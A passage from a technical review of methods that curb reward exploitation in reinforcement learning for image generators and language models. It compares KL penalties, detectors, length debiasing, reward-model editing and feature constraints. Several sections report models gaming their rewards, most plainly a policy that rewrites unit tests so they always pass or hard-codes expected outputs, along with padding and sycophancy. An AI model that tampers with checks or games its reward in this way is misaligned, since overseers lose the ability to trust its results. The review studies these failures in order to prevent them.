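The values of β are also misleading, because a weight of 0.04 on a tenth of the pictures averages 0.004 over the batch, less than half the weight in the uniform run. One useful control would apply the 0.04 penalty to a random tenth of the pictures, and another would apply a weight of 0.004 to all of them. If either did as well as GARDO, the benefit would not come from choosing suspicious pictures.

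Resets weaken the penalty further. With a reset at least every 100 steps, 2,000 steps contain at least 20 rounds of training. If each round reached its optimum with every picture penalized, the result would match a single run with β = 0.04 / 20 = 0.002, but actual training falls well short of those optima. The resets may also help by themselves, as they did in the text experiments of Ackermann and colleagues. No run used gating without resets, or resets with a uniform penalty, so the experiment cannot separate the effects of gating and resets.

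Results from another paper suggest that a uniform penalty can reach a higher reward than GARDO. *Diffusion Reinforcement Learning via Centered Reward Distillation* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) lists a Flow-GRPO run with a KL penalty that started from the same model and scored 0.95 on GenEval. Its PickScore was 22.37, compared with 22.34 for the original model in the same evaluation. GARDO's PickScore was 22.34, compared with 22.40 for the original model in GARDO's own evaluation. Small differences between the two evaluations could account for gaps of this size, but GARDO has no clear advantage here. Its main benefit in the GenEval experiment may be reaching a high proxy reward sooner.

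An additional experiment by He and colleagues gives better evidence for GARDO. It used DiffusionNFT, a reinforcement learning method that trains on finished pictures with fresh noise added, and set β = 0.04 in both arms. After 1,200 steps, the uniform penalty had reached 0.90 on GenEval, 10.04 on HPSv3 and 21.96 on PickScore. GARDO reached 0.95, 12.17 and 22.59 after 400 steps. A higher proxy reward usually comes with more exploitation, so GARDO's slightly higher GenEval score biases the comparison against it. The result is good evidence for GARDO as a whole, but the resets, the diversity term and the shorter training could each have contributed.

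A counting task tested whether the model's training carried over to new prompts. He and colleagues trained it on prompts with one to nine objects, then asked for ten. The original model got 1% right. GARDO and unpenalized GRPO both reached 77% accuracy on the training task, but on ten objects GARDO got 38% right and unpenalized GRPO 28%. A uniform penalty of 0.01 gave 27%, and one of 0.04 gave 9%. On eleven objects, the gap between GARDO and unpenalized GRPO shrank to three points, 18% against 15%.

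### Scaling the penalty with the reward

Zhu and colleagues also vary the strength of the KL penalty from picture to picture, but they use the proxy reward itself to set it:

β(x) = β · r(x), where r(x) is between 0 and 1

The penalty rises with a picture's score. It is zero for a picture that fails the task completely, so the model can change freely to correct it, and reaches full strength for a picture that scores near 1, which is meant to stop the model from pushing the score further by exploiting loopholes. In the ablation, this scaling made the reward rise faster with little visible loss of quality.

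The rule treats an exploit and a genuine success alike if they have the same score, so the swap argument applies to it. GARDO's auxiliary models do supply some outside information, even if that information is unreliable.

The two methods also handle the reference model in opposite ways. Zhu and colleagues penalize the policy for moving away from the original model throughout training, because each update of the reference lets the reward pull the policy further away. In an experiment on rendering text, a reference that followed the policy too quickly led to plain text on flat backgrounds, which scored well for text but left out the rest of the scene. GARDO has no permanent anchor to the original model. On its own text task, the text score rose from 0.92 to 0.96 between 600 and 1,400 steps, while HPSv3, a held-out measure of quality, fell slightly from 9.75 to 9.51.

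The full version of Zhu and colleagues' method scored 0.93 on GenEval and improved on the original model in aesthetics, PickScore and HPS. These results may be partly due to a stronger anchor. The method pulls the policy toward the original model run with classifier-free guidance, a sampling technique that makes images follow the prompt more closely and usually makes them better.

### A detector for malformed objects

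ArtifactReward targets a defect that designers can identify. Hong and colleagues trained Janus-Pro separately with four rewards: HPS, the object detector Grounding DINO, a language model that judges how well pictures match their prompts, and HPS combined with Grounding DINO. All four runs produced pictures with structural faults, such as bent tennis rackets, duplicated limbs and a human body with a bear's head.

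They built a detector for these faults without training a new network. Qwen2.5-VL-7B, an open model that reads both text and images, answers whether a picture contains unrealistic artifacts. The only thing that changes is the wording of the question. An optimization procedure starts with a simple question, collects pictures that the model classifies wrongly, and has a language model analyze the errors and rewrite the question. It keeps the versions that best separate clean pictures from defective ones and repeats the process. The final reward is the probability of "no" as a share of the total probability of "yes" and "no":

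R = p(no) / (p(yes) + p(no))

This detector scored the clean picture higher in 161 of the 202 pairs and tied in two. ImageReward, the best of the existing models tested, scored the clean picture higher in 133.

Hong and colleagues then added the detector's score to the training reward. The results below are from WISE, a benchmark on which GPT-4o rates the pictures. Each cell gives the score without the detector, then with it.

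| Model and training reward | Realism | Aesthetics |
|---|---|---|
| Janus-Pro-1B, HPS | 0.4515 → 0.5760 | 0.6115 → 0.5470 |
| Janus-Pro-1B, Grounding DINO | 0.4100 → 0.5550 | 0.4395 → 0.5065 |
| Janus-Pro-1B, both | 0.4805 → 0.5765 | 0.5960 → 0.5210 |
| Janus-Pro-7B, HPS | 0.4745 → 0.6605 | 0.6530 → 0.5815 |
| Janus-Pro-7B, Grounding DINO | 0.5170 → 0.6295 | 0.5435 → 0.5465 |

The 7B model shows exploitation most clearly. HPS training raised its aesthetics score from 0.5528 to 0.6530 but lowered its realism from 0.5470 to 0.4745. Adding the detector raised realism well above the original level but reversed most of the gain in aesthetics.

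That loss probably occurred because the detector removed some of the exaggerated color that HPS encourages, an explanation Hong and colleagues also give. The aesthetics score fell by 0.05 to 0.09 in runs whose reward included HPS and by about 0.01 at most in the others. In the Grounding DINO runs, the detector left the score unchanged or improved it, which suggests that it does not overcorrect by penalizing attractive pictures that contain no faults.

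The table also allows a rough test of whether targeting matters, since any second reward might reduce exploitation by diluting HPS. When Hong and colleagues added Grounding DINO to HPS, realism rose by 0.03 for the 1B model and 0.10 for the 7B model. Adding the artifact detector instead raised it by 0.12 and 0.19. Dilution could therefore account for about a quarter of the detector's gain in the 1B model and half in the 7B model. The rest probably came from using a reward that addresses the right defect.

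The experiment didn't test a stronger KL penalty, so it doesn't show that using the detector is better than increasing the uniform penalty. The detector and the WISE judge, which provides the main metric, are both models that answer questions about pictures, so they may miss the same faults. Gains were smaller on a second benchmark that uses different judges. There, the HPS-trained 1B model's perception score rose from 0.4240 to 0.4464, and its prompt-matching score barely changed.

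### Penalizing drift toward photorealism

No published image study appears to have penalized drift in a named feature and compared the result with a uniform KL penalty at the same proxy reward. Saturation and brightness would be easy features to penalize because software can compute them from the pixels. Some researchers measure such features without penalizing them. In *The Reward Was in Your Data All Along*, Beltran-Velez, Friedrich and colleagues (2026) first train a generator to produce pictures that a classifier cannot tell from real ones, then train it on human preferences. This order targets no particular feature, but it gives a better trade-off between preference reward and image fidelity and reduces oversaturation and excessive brightness, two well-known symptoms of reward exploitation.

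Ban, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards*, come closest to a drift penalty on a named feature. They trained FLUX.2-dev, a 32-billion-parameter image generator, on a combination of rewards. One was a preference model based on about five million votes from Arena, where people compare the outputs of anonymous models. The others checked whether pictures contained what the prompt asked for and, for strict prompts, nothing else.

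They then examined 205 prompts on which the best trained model had failed and found two recurring exploits. The model added garbled text that nobody had requested, and it drifted toward photorealism even when the prompt asked for a cartoon or a storybook illustration. Garbled text is visible in a single picture, but excessive photorealism is hard to judge without a comparison. Their detector therefore compares the policy's picture with the frozen original model's picture for the same prompt to check whether the policy has moved closer to a photograph. It compares each pair in both orders to cancel out any bias toward the first or second picture.

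A detected exploit cancels any positive preference reward. If s is the picture's preference score, standardized so that the batch average is zero, and V is 1 when a detector finds a fault and 0 otherwise, the score becomes

s − V · max(s, 0)

If a picture has a fault, a reward of s = 1.5 drops to 0, while a reward of s = −0.5 stays at −0.5. A clean picture gets no bonus, so the policy cannot raise its reward just by satisfying the detector.

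The veto made almost no difference to overall quality. Ban and colleagues had Gemini 3.5 Flash compare pictures from the trained and original models. The trained model won 64.2% of comparisons without the veto and 63.5% with it. With GPT-5.4 as the judge, the figures were 56.1% and 56.7%. Each figure comes from a single training run, so differences this small mean little.

The models with and without the veto won for different reasons. Clean text accounted for 9% of wins with the veto and 3% without it, while faithfulness to the prompt accounted for 16% with it and 9% without it. They also often failed on different prompts. The model without the veto clearly lost on 204 prompts and the model with it on 234, but only 92 of those prompts were the same. Averaging the two models' weights raised the win rate to 66.0%. In live votes on Arena, the averaged model scored 1202 and the model without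 the veto scored 1190, but the margin of error was about 13 points.

The results depended far more on how the detector entered the reward than on whether one was used. When Ban and colleagues added compliance as another reward, the win rate fell to 52.6%. They attribute this to the policy learning to satisfy the detector, but scaling could also explain it. If they standardized compliance like the other rewards, a fault found in only 5% of pictures would put each faulty picture about 4.4 standard deviations below the mean, enough to outweigh the other rewards. Hong and colleagues had better results with an added detector, but theirs gave a graded probability instead of a yes-or-no verdict.

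Applying the veto to every prompt also did harm, lowering the win rate from 63.5% to 55.9%. This is overcorrection in the strict sense, because the veto sometimes penalized a feature the user wanted. A drift toward photorealism, for example, is a fault in a cartoon but an improvement when the prompt asks for a photograph. The main version therefore uses each detector only on prompts where the exploit it detects would be a fault. When PickScore replaced the Arena preference model, however, this restriction made no measurable difference under the same judge, with win rates of 57.1% and 57.0%.

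## Experiments that target length and other visible features of text

Length is the best-studied exploit in text, and software can count it exactly. Text researchers have therefore been able to compare a correction for one specific feature with a well-tuned KL penalty, a comparison that the image literature lacks.

### A separate head for length

Lichang Chen, Chen Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *ODIN*, gave a reward model two outputs, or heads, on top of one shared network. The quality head, r_Q, should score content, and the length head, r_L, should absorb whatever credit annotators give to length. The sum r_Q + r_L has to predict the annotators' choices through the usual Bradley–Terry loss. A second loss separates the heads:

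|corr(r_Q, length)| − corr(r_L, length)

Here corr is the correlation across a training batch. The loss reaches its minimum of −1 when the length head's output is perfectly correlated with length and the quality head's output is uncorrelated with it. A third term pushes the two heads' weight vectors toward a right angle, so that the heads use different features of the shared network. After training the reward model, the developers discard the length head and train the policy on r_Q alone.

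On held-out comparisons, the rank correlation between reward and length was 0.422 for an ordinary reward model and 0.008 for ODIN, while accuracy fell only from 70.1% to 69.2%. However, ODIN still chose the longer answer more often than annotators did on the same test set. When annotators had preferred the shorter answer, ODIN agreed with them 45.4% of the time and the ordinary model 39.3%, both below chance. Annotators preferred the longer answer in 66% of pairs. Together these figures imply that ODIN picked the longer answer in about 73% of all pairs, and the ordinary model in about 78%. The correlation probably doesn't reflect this preference because it pools answers to different prompts, whereas each comparison is between two answers to the same prompt.

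The policy experiments started from Vicuna-7B, an open chat model whose answers averaged 220 tokens. GPT-4 compared each policy's answers to 300 prompts with Vicuna's, which gave a win score of

50 + 100 · (wins − losses) / comparisons

GPT-4 also tends to favor long answers, so the researchers plotted the win score against average length and compared each method's best score at a given length.

The baselines were well tuned, with PPO runs that tried KL weights from 0.0025 to 0.02 and various learning rates, limits on update size and caps on the reward. A larger β prevented excessive length, but the policy stayed close to Vicuna and its win score fell, much as the linear model predicts. With a cap on the reward, β made little difference. Smaller updates gained about 2.5 points at a given length. Subtracting α · length from the reward also helped, though less than ODIN did. For answers of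 210 tokens or more, ODIN's best policies beat the best baselines under both PPO and a simpler algorithm, ReMax, even though the baselines' best runs came from a larger search.

Eight students compared answers from ODIN's policies with answers of about the same length from policies trained with a length penalty. They preferred ODIN's answers, and the margin grew as the answers got longer.

Every run, including ODIN's, kept its KL penalty, so the experiment shows that a length correction adds something to a KL penalty but not whether it could replace one. ODIN's developers also tested reasoning, reading, general knowledge and truthfulness, which the correction did not target. At an average length of 230 tokens, ODIN's policy stayed within 0.2 points of Vicuna on the first three. On TruthfulQA it scored 34.6, compared with 32.7 for Vicuna and 33.9 for the policy trained on the ordinary reward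 model. These benchmarks do not measure whether the policy's answers had become more confident or more agreeable.

### Length bias after ODIN

Later work casts doubt on the goal of zero correlation between reward and length. *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance* (2025) compared several length-debiased reward models trained on a newer preference dataset. The paper's own method had the lowest correlation, at 0.468. Some of that correlation may be legitimate, because longer responses can contain useful detail. Policies trained on the debiased reward models kept their reasoning ability and knowledge, so reducing length bias does not have to make a policy less capable.

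The bias can also favor short answers. In *Unlocking the Critic* (2026), a learned critic scored answers. Long answers in its training data were less often correct, so part of the link between length and score was accurate and the rest was bias. The experimenters varied how much of the bias they removed. They measured the strength of each correction in groups of eight answers by dividing the spread of the correction by the score gap between correct and incorrect answers (0.256). The policy exploited whatever length dependence remained, and whether its answers grew or shrank depended on the strength of the correction. Accuracy changed with length, but the paper attributes both changes to the correction and does not conclude that longer answers are better.

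### Making the reward independent of a feature

ODIN's loss discourages any correlation between the quality score and length. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Reward Hacking*, aim for counterfactual invariance, meaning that the reward would stay the same if only an answer's length changed. Testing this directly would require a second version of every answer, identical except in length, which is very hard to write. They therefore enforce only that the distribution of rewards is the same at every length, a weaker condition that any invariant reward must meet.

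Their method sorts answers into bins by length and adds a penalty to the reward model's training loss:

loss = Bradley–Terry loss + λ · Σ MMD(p_m, p_m′)

The sum runs over all pairs of bins, and p_m is the distribution of rewards in bin m. MMD is the maximum mean discrepancy, the measure that DFR applied to finished pictures. If short answers mostly score near 1 and long answers near 3, the penalty is large, and training pushes the two distributions together.

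This unconditional version also removes real information if long answers are better more often. A conditional version compares long chosen answers only with short chosen answers, and long rejected answers only with short rejected ones. It lets the reward rise with length to the extent that annotators chose longer answers, so it can preserve their bias toward length as well as their judgment of quality.

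In the length experiment, Wang and colleagues trained Llama-3 8B policies on 60 combinations of bin count, λ and KL weight. For the baseline, they used an ordinary reward model with a length penalty and did 56 training runs, covering the same four KL weights, two learning rates and seven length-penalty strengths, including zero. Eight of the baseline runs therefore used only a KL penalty, but the results combine them with the rest. Both versions of the method achieved higher win scores than the baseline at a given length, and the reward models trained with a larger λ ranked shorter answers higher. As with ODIN, both arms kept the KL penalty. The experiment did not track any other bias.

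Separate experiments applied the method to other features, with mixed results. To test sycophancy, the researchers built training data in which 80% of the chosen answers began with "Yes, you are right." A policy trained on the ordinary reward model used the phrase in all 50 sampled answers on 92.7% of test prompts. The unconditional version reduced this to 62.6% and the conditional version to 19.8%. But the user's suggestion in these prompts was always correct, so the experiment is a better measure of a verbal habit than of harmful agreement.

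In another test, policies classified film reviews after training on data that linked positive reviews with particular topics, such as music. On reviews that mentioned the topic, average accuracy was 73.9% with the ordinary reward model, 88.0% with the unconditional version and 57.6% with the conditional version. The conditional version reduced the bias most, so its lower accuracy looks like overcorrection. It had worked better for sycophancy, which suggests that designers need to test both versions on each new feature.

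### Removing a direction from the reward model

*One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, ICML 2026) introduces mechanistic reward shaping, a method that edits a finished reward model without retraining it. The method needs pairs of answers that differ mainly in the unwanted feature. For length, the researchers had a language model write longer versions of correct solutions to school mathematics problems. For uncertainty, they put "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" before an answer.

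From the reward model's final-layer activations, h, at the end of each answer, they compute the usual difference of averages and rescale it to length one, which gives a direction p. They then remove that direction from every activation before the model computes its reward:

h′ = h − α · (p·h) · p, usually with α = 1

If the reward is a linear function of the activations, w·h, the edit subtracts α · (w·p) · (p·h) from the reward. For example, with α = 1, if an answer's activation along the length direction is 3 and each unit adds 0.4 to the reward, the edit subtracts 1.2. The method therefore edits the reward using a feature internal to the reward model. Most of the directions came from about 500 examples per dataset. One length direction came from the two longest and two shortest of 64 sampled answers to each of 293 prompts, without human labels.

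Fein and colleagues measured how often each of five reward models scored a correct solution above an incorrect one. Some correct solutions were concise, averaging 171 words, and others were verbose, averaging 477. The incorrect solutions averaged 184 words.

| Reward model | Concise correct | Verbose correct | Verbose correct, after the edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 49.5% | 83.7% | 46.6% |
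| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 81.2% | 56.2% | 75.5% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 75.2% | 67.7% | 69.8% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 84.9% | 71.0% | 81.4% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 79.3% | 67.5% | 75.9% |

DeBERTa, the oldest model, did not distinguish correct solutions from incorrect ones at ordinary lengths but gave padded solutions high scores. The four newer models gave correct solutions lower scores when they were long. Their developers had curated the training data to remove the usual length bias, which may have created the opposite one. The edit moved all five models toward treating short and long solutions equally, although the change for Skywork-Llama-8B was not statistically significant.

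The uncertainty edit worked even better. Hedging a correct answer lowered the five models' accuracy by an average of 22.6 percentage points before the edit and had almost no average effect afterwards. In only some of the models, the edit also reduced position bias, the tendency to favor an answer because of its place in a list.

At full strength, an edit can remove useful information. Fein and colleagues attached different confidence levels to each answer and recorded which level the reward model scored highest. They then measured the correlation between that level and the answer's correctness. Removing the confidence directions raised this correlation from 0.18 to 0.39 for Skywork-Qwen-8B but lowered it from 0.35 to 0.13 for Skywork-Llama-8B. At half strength, the correlation for Skywork-Llama-8B stayed at 0.35.

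The edit worked poorly on sycophancy. Even when reward models could identify the right answer on their own, they favored a user's wrong suggestion 24% to 63% of the time, depending on the model. Removing the agreement direction from Skywork-Qwen-8B cut agreement with wrong suggestions on one benchmark from 36.5% to 16.0%, but it also cut agreement with correct ones from 57.0% to 16.8%. For AllenAI-Llama-8B on a set of mathematics questions, agreement with wrong suggestions rose from 75.6% to 88.7%, while agreement with correct ones fell from 96.3% to 27.6%. A linear classifier using the models' activations had trouble distinguishing the two kinds of agreement, so one direction probably encodes both.

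The researchers also found that rewards correlated with how closely an answer resembled the writing of particular language models. The correlations averaged about 0.1 and reached 0.37 in one case. They expect a single linear edit to fail here too, because the style signal is entangled with content.

This study trained no policies, so it includes no comparison with a KL penalty. The nearest substitute is a test in which each reward model picks the best of 64 sampled answers. This limits the KL divergence from the original model to log 64 − 63/64, or about 3.2, whichever reward model picks, so selecting with the edited and unedited models applies similar optimization pressure. On open-ended prompts, the length edit improved a length-adjusted win rate for four of the five reward models and lowered it for AllenAI-Llama-8B. On school mathematics, average accuracy rose from 62.1% to 62.8%, but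 DeBERTa accounted for the whole gain.

Fein and colleagues used RewardBench2, a broad test of reward models, to check whether their edits affected qualities they did not target. Average accuracy fell from 70.1% to 69.3% with the length edit, and was the same with several edits combined. This suggests that the edits largely preserve general ability, but the test does not measure whether a policy trained on the edited reward would exploit some other feature.

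### A flat penalty for tampering with tests

Some exploits are discrete acts that software can detect. *Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) introduces a task in which a model must combine given numbers to reach a target. The model edits two files, one for its solution and one containing the test. The proxy reward is 1 if the test passes, and the true reward is 1 if the arithmetic is right. A model can earn the proxy reward by rewriting the test so that it always passes, or by changing the target to a number it can reach.

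Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct almost never cheated after fine-tuning on about 15,600 solutions written by a stronger model, 1.2% of which involved cheating. Reinforcement learning on the proxy reward then raised its cheating rate to 96%.

The targeted correction subtracts a fixed penalty p from the reward for a detected exploit:

- A correct solution earns 1.
- An exploit that passes the test earns 1 − p.
- An answer that fails the test earns 0.

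An exploit still scores higher than an honest failure. GRPO raises the probability of answers that score above their group's average, so the size of the penalty p matters. Suppose a group of eight contains two correct answers, one exploit and five failures. With p = 0.5, the exploit scores 0.5 against an average of 0.31, so training reinforces it. With p = 0.75, it scores 0.25 against an average of 0.28, so training discourages it. The penalty therefore works best when the model can already solve a fair share of the problems.

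Khalifa and colleagues tried penalties of 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75. All three brought cheating below 20%, and larger penalties worked better. True reward recovered and kept improving throughout training. Instructions not to tamper with the test also suppressed cheating, but true reward fell to zero under the stricter wording and settled near 0.4 under the milder one. Removing the cheating examples before the initial fine-tuning worked best. Cheating stayed near zero, and true reward reached about 0.78.

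The penalty also reduced exploitation on tasks outside its training. On HumanEval, a set of programming problems, the exploitation rate among solutions that passed the visible tests fell from 0.38 without the penalty to 0.15 as the penalty increased. On LeetCode problems it fell from 0.14 to 0.03. Models used a different exploit there, writing the expected outputs of the visible tests directly into their solutions. The reductions fit the linear model's prediction for positively correlated exploits, but the rate on HumanEval remained above the original model's 0.03. A language model identified the exploits, and its agreement with human labels ranged from moderate to substantial.

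The training penalty needs a much more reliable detector than that. In Countdown-Code, comparing the edited files with the originals catches every exploit without checking the arithmetic. The same comparison would miss outputs hard-coded into an otherwise legitimate solution file. Extending the penalty to ordinary programming tasks would therefore require another detector, which the policy might learn to evade.

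Khalifa and colleagues did not compare their penalty with a KL penalty, and their published training settings list no KL weight. A KL penalty might well have worked, since the model rarely cheated before reinforcement learning. In Zhao and colleagues' coding experiment, a KL penalty eliminated a similar loophole but also removed most of the benefit of training. Whether the flat penalty preserves more true reward than a tuned KL penalty remains untested. Khalifa and colleagues measured no untargeted features apart from the two programming benchmarks.

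### When an exploit is cheap to measure

Test tampering is close to an ideal case for a targeted penalty. Software can detect it, and the right amount is zero on every prompt because it never helps the user. Length is just as easy to measure, but the right length varies by prompt.

The correlation between reward and answer length does not measure length bias. Across RewardBench2, AllenAI-Llama-8B's rewards had a correlation of 0.37 with length, even though the model gave lower rewards to correct solutions for being long. The edit that repaired most of this raised the correlation to 0.44. A designer who watched only the correlation would have seen a growing bias toward long answers and concluded that the edit had failed. Pairs of answers that differ in length but not in correctness give a better test, and a few hundred are enough.

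With such a test, designers can correct an easy, measurable exploit and keep a weaker KL penalty for the exploits they have not identified. ODIN provides the most direct evidence for this combination, because it outperformed a tuned KL penalty at equal length. But neither ODIN's developers nor Wang and colleagues measured how confident their policies' answers were after correcting for length, which matters because a length penalty made answers overconfident and less accurate in Lamparth and colleagues' training run.

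## Experiments that constrain a language model's internal features or updates

Software can count words and compare files, but it cannot easily detect needless caution or a solution that only looks complete. Some researchers therefore constrain the model's activations or weight updates, which can work against exploits that nobody has written a detector for. However, an internal direction may correlate with an exploit without causing it, and suppressing the direction would then leave the exploit in place.

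### An information bottleneck in the reward model

InfoRM, the reward model in *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, compresses each answer before scoring it. A language model with an extra output layer turns the answer into a normal distribution over a vector s, with a mean and a variance for each component. A small network g then computes the reward from a sample of s. For each pair of answers, training maximizes

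log σ(g(s_chosen) − g(s_rejected)) − κ · [KL(p(s | chosen) ‖ N) + KL(p(s | rejected) ‖ N)]

where N is a standard normal distribution and κ sets the price of information. The first term is the usual Bradley–Terry objective, and the second makes it costly for s to depend on the answer.

In an information bottleneck, a component with mean μ and standard deviation τ incurs a penalty of ½(μ² + τ² − 1 − log τ²). A component that doesn't depend on the answer has mean 0 and standard deviation 1, so its penalty is zero. Suppose another component encodes length, with a mean of 2 for long answers, −2 for short ones, and a standard deviation of 0.5. Its penalty is 2.3 per answer, and training keeps it only if encoding length improves the predictions enough to outweigh that penalty.

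The bottleneck removes information that doesn't help predict the annotators' choices. A bias the annotators share does help predict them, so the bottleneck should not obviously remove a preference for length. Yet policies trained on InfoRM wrote much shorter answers than policies trained on an ordinary reward model. Perhaps length and useful detail overlap so much that the bottleneck keeps only the better predictor.

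GPT-4 labeled exploitative answers from the trained policies, using a list of known symptoms such as excessive caution, irrelevance and repetition. In InfoRM's compressed space, these answers lay far from the supervised model's answers, while the policy's other answers stayed close to them. The pattern held for four language models and fifteen datasets. In an ordinary reward model's activations, outliers did not reliably correspond to exploitation.

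The researchers measure how far an answer lies from the supervised model's answers by its Mahalanobis distance:

D = √((s − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (s − μ))

Here μ and Σ are the mean and covariance of s over the supervised model's answers. The distance measures how far s is from the mean in standard deviations, accounting for correlations between components. For example, if two components have zero mean, unit variance and a correlation of 0.9, the points (2, 2) and (2, −2) have the same Euclidean distance from the mean. But (2, 2) has a distance of 2.1 under this measure, while (2, −2) has a distance of 8.9 because it goes against the correlation.

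The penalty, called IBL, replaces the KL penalty, and training maximizes r − γ · D. In the theory's linear model, the KL divergence is half the squared Mahalanobis distance of the drift. IBL therefore resembles a KL penalty computed on the reward model's compressed features instead of on tokens. It is uniform across those features, but it does not restrict changes to anything they do not capture, such as the exact wording. Because it measures each answer separately, it also penalizes good answers that are unusual.

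The table compares policies trained on InfoRM with IBL against those trained on InfoRM with a KL penalty. GPT-4 judged the answers, and the remaining comparisons were ties.

| Model | Helpfulness prompts: IBL wins / loses | Harmlessness prompts: IBL wins / loses |
|---|---|---|
| Llama2-7B | 57.0% / 13.0% | 30.0% / 24.2% |
| Mistral-7B | 50.7% / 15.9% | 33.3% / 27.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 51.2% / 17.0% | 31.6% / 27.5% |
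| Llama3-8B | 62.4% / 16.8% | 32.0% / 26.0% |

IBL's lead over the KL penalty is large on helpfulness prompts, where InfoRM had already eliminated visible exploitation without any penalty, and small on harmlessness prompts, where some exploitation remained. Most of the lead therefore probably came from letting the policy improve further, not from preventing more exploitation. On harmlessness prompts, an ordinary reward model with a KL penalty beat InfoRM without a penalty for two of the four models. The comparisons did not match the policies on proxy reward or KL divergence, so a weaker KL penalty might have closed part of the gap on helpfulness.

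### Constraints on sparse features

InfoRM's compressed vector still mixes many properties together. A sparse autoencoder is a network that tries to separate them. It converts an activation vector h into a much longer vector c, then reconstructs h from c:

c = ReLU(W_enc h + b), ĥ = W_decᵀ c

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Training minimizes ‖h − ĥ‖² + a · Σ|cᵢ|, which favors an accurate reconstruction from few active features. Ideally each feature then responds to one recognizable thing, such as French text. *Constrain Alignment with Sparse Autoencoders* (Yin, Leong and colleagues, 2025) used an autoencoder in which fewer than 50 of 16,000 features were strongly active at once.

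Yin and colleagues, whose experiments date from 2024, fine-tuned Gemma 2 models by preference optimization, which learns directly from pairs of chosen and rejected answers without a separate reward model. Their method, FPO, averages each feature over an answer and measures its change from the reference model:

D = (1/k) · Σ (c̄ᵢ − c̄ᵢ⁰)²

The sum covers whichever features are most active in either model, so FPO is another uniform penalty. The loss discourages changes in these features on rejected answers. It also includes the changes on chosen answers, but training treats those as a constant, so they are not penalized.

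FPO performed about as well as TDPO-2, a method that computes the KL divergence token by token. FPO won 50.9% of length-adjusted comparisons on a standard chat benchmark with the 2B model and 50.2% with the 9B model, and the two methods' outputs were equally varied. FPO used about 17% less memory, because the reference model's few active features can be computed beforehand and stored. The experiment was an early demonstration that change can be measured in features instead of token probabilities, but it did not show that doing so produces a better policy.

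Another experiment by Yin and colleagues came closer to a targeted penalty by constraining only chosen features. Constraining the features for French cut French output from 80% to 3%, while German and Italian remained at 45% and 50%. Constraining features related to harmful content lowered the success rate of attacks on the model from 30% to 5%. But constraining safety-related features raised the attack success rate to 80%, presumably because the model could no longer learn to refuse. These results show that the constraints can be selective, but that choosing the wrong features can make a model much more vulnerable to attacks. None of the behaviors tested was an exploit of a reward model.

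*The Anatomy of Alignment* (2025) performs preference optimization by training an adapter to strengthen or weaken sparse features. Two other papers apply sparse autoencoders to the reward model. *SAFER* (2025) looks for features that differ strongly between chosen and rejected answers, uses GPT-4o to select those related to safety, and tests them by altering the preference data. *Causal Reward Adjustment* (2025) finds features whose activity differs between exploitative and normal reasoning steps, then removes their influence from the score.

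### Rebuilding a reward without its exploitative part

*IR³* starts with a policy that already exploits its reward and tries to repair it. The method needs samples from that policy and from the original model, but no access to the reward model. It relies on the formula for the optimal policy, which rearranges to

r(y)/β = log(π⋆(y) / π₀(y)) + log Z

The ratio of an answer's probability under the fine-tuned model to its probability under the original therefore determines its reward, up to a scale and a constant for each prompt. To estimate the reward, a new network R learns to pick out one answer from the fine-tuned model among four from the original. The probability it assigns to answer i is exp(Rᵢ) / Σ exp(Rⱼ). Across five reward models, the rank correlation between reconstructed and actual rewards was 0.81 to 0.89.

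A sparse autoencoder then splits the reconstructed reward into a sum of contributions from separate features, which is possible because the network's last step is linear. The method flags a feature if its average contribution on known exploits is positive and more than two standard deviations above its usual average. This requires roughly 100 to 500 labeled exploits. For length bias, the method flagged 22 features in four groups: wordy elaboration, restatement, unnecessary caveats and list-like padding.

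The flagged features make up R_hack and the others make up R_clean. Four variants use this split to retrain the policy:

- A trains on R_clean alone.
- B trains on R_clean − η · R_hack, so that exploitation costs reward.
- C trains on R_clean while holding the average of R_hack below a ceiling, typically 10% to 20% of its original level.
- D samples several answers per prompt from the exploiting policy, picks the best under B's reward, discards those with too much R_hack and trains the policy to imitate the rest.

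The first two columns below come from a synthetic test in which the true reward was known.

| Method | True reward | Proxy minus true reward | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO on the proxy | 3.52 | 1.86 | 23.4% |
| KL penalty, β = 0.02 | 3.78 | 1.42 | 18.2% |
| InfoRM | 3.95 | 1.08 | 14.5% |
| A: clean reward | 4.21 | 0.62 | 10.8% |
| B: subtraction | 4.38 | 0.41 | 8.2% |
| C: ceiling | 4.35 | 0.45 | 8.8% |
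| D: imitation | 4.12 | 0.71 | 11.5% |

Variant A probably trails B and C because its KL term holds the new policy close to the exploiting one. Two answers with equal clean reward therefore keep the probability ratio they had under the exploiting policy, even if one is heavily padded. B and C make the padded answer less likely. C is also the most similar of the four to a drift penalty, since it strengthens the correction when the policy's average R_hack is above the ceiling and relaxes it when the average is below. D achieves about 70% to 80% of B's improvement with half the computation.

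The KL penalty and B are not compared at the same proxy reward. Adding the first two columns gives the proxy reward, which is 5.38 for plain PPO, 5.20 for the KL penalty and 4.79 for B. Relative to plain PPO, the KL penalty raised true reward by 0.26 points and lowered proxy reward by 0.18. If a stronger KL penalty continued at that rate, its true reward would be about 4.37 at B's proxy reward, almost the same as B's. The rate may well fall before then, but the comparison includes only one KL weight, so it cannot show whether B would outperform a stronger KL penalty. All four variants also used labeled exploits, which the KL baseline did not.

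### Permitted directions for weight updates

Trusted-direction projection requires examples of honest work instead of examples of exploitation. Deng and colleagues start with a few steps of supervised training on clean data. They then decompose the change in each weight matrix into simple parts:

ΔW = Σ σᵢ uᵢ vᵢᵀ

In each part, vᵢ picks out a pattern in the layer's input, uᵢ is the resulting change in its output, and σᵢ is the size of the effect. This is the singular value decomposition, which lists the largest parts first. The first K of the vectors uᵢ define the trusted subspace, and K is its rank. During reinforcement learning, the method replaces each gradient G with

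G′ = Σ wᵢ uᵢ (uᵢᵀ G), where wᵢ = σᵢ / (σ₁ + … + σ_K)

and the sum runs over the K trusted directions. If K is 2 and the sizes are 3 and 1, the gradient along the first direction keeps a weight of 0.75 and the gradient along the second keeps 0.25. Everything else in the gradient disappears. The projection does not restrict the input patterns, so the policy can still learn to make a permitted change in new situations.

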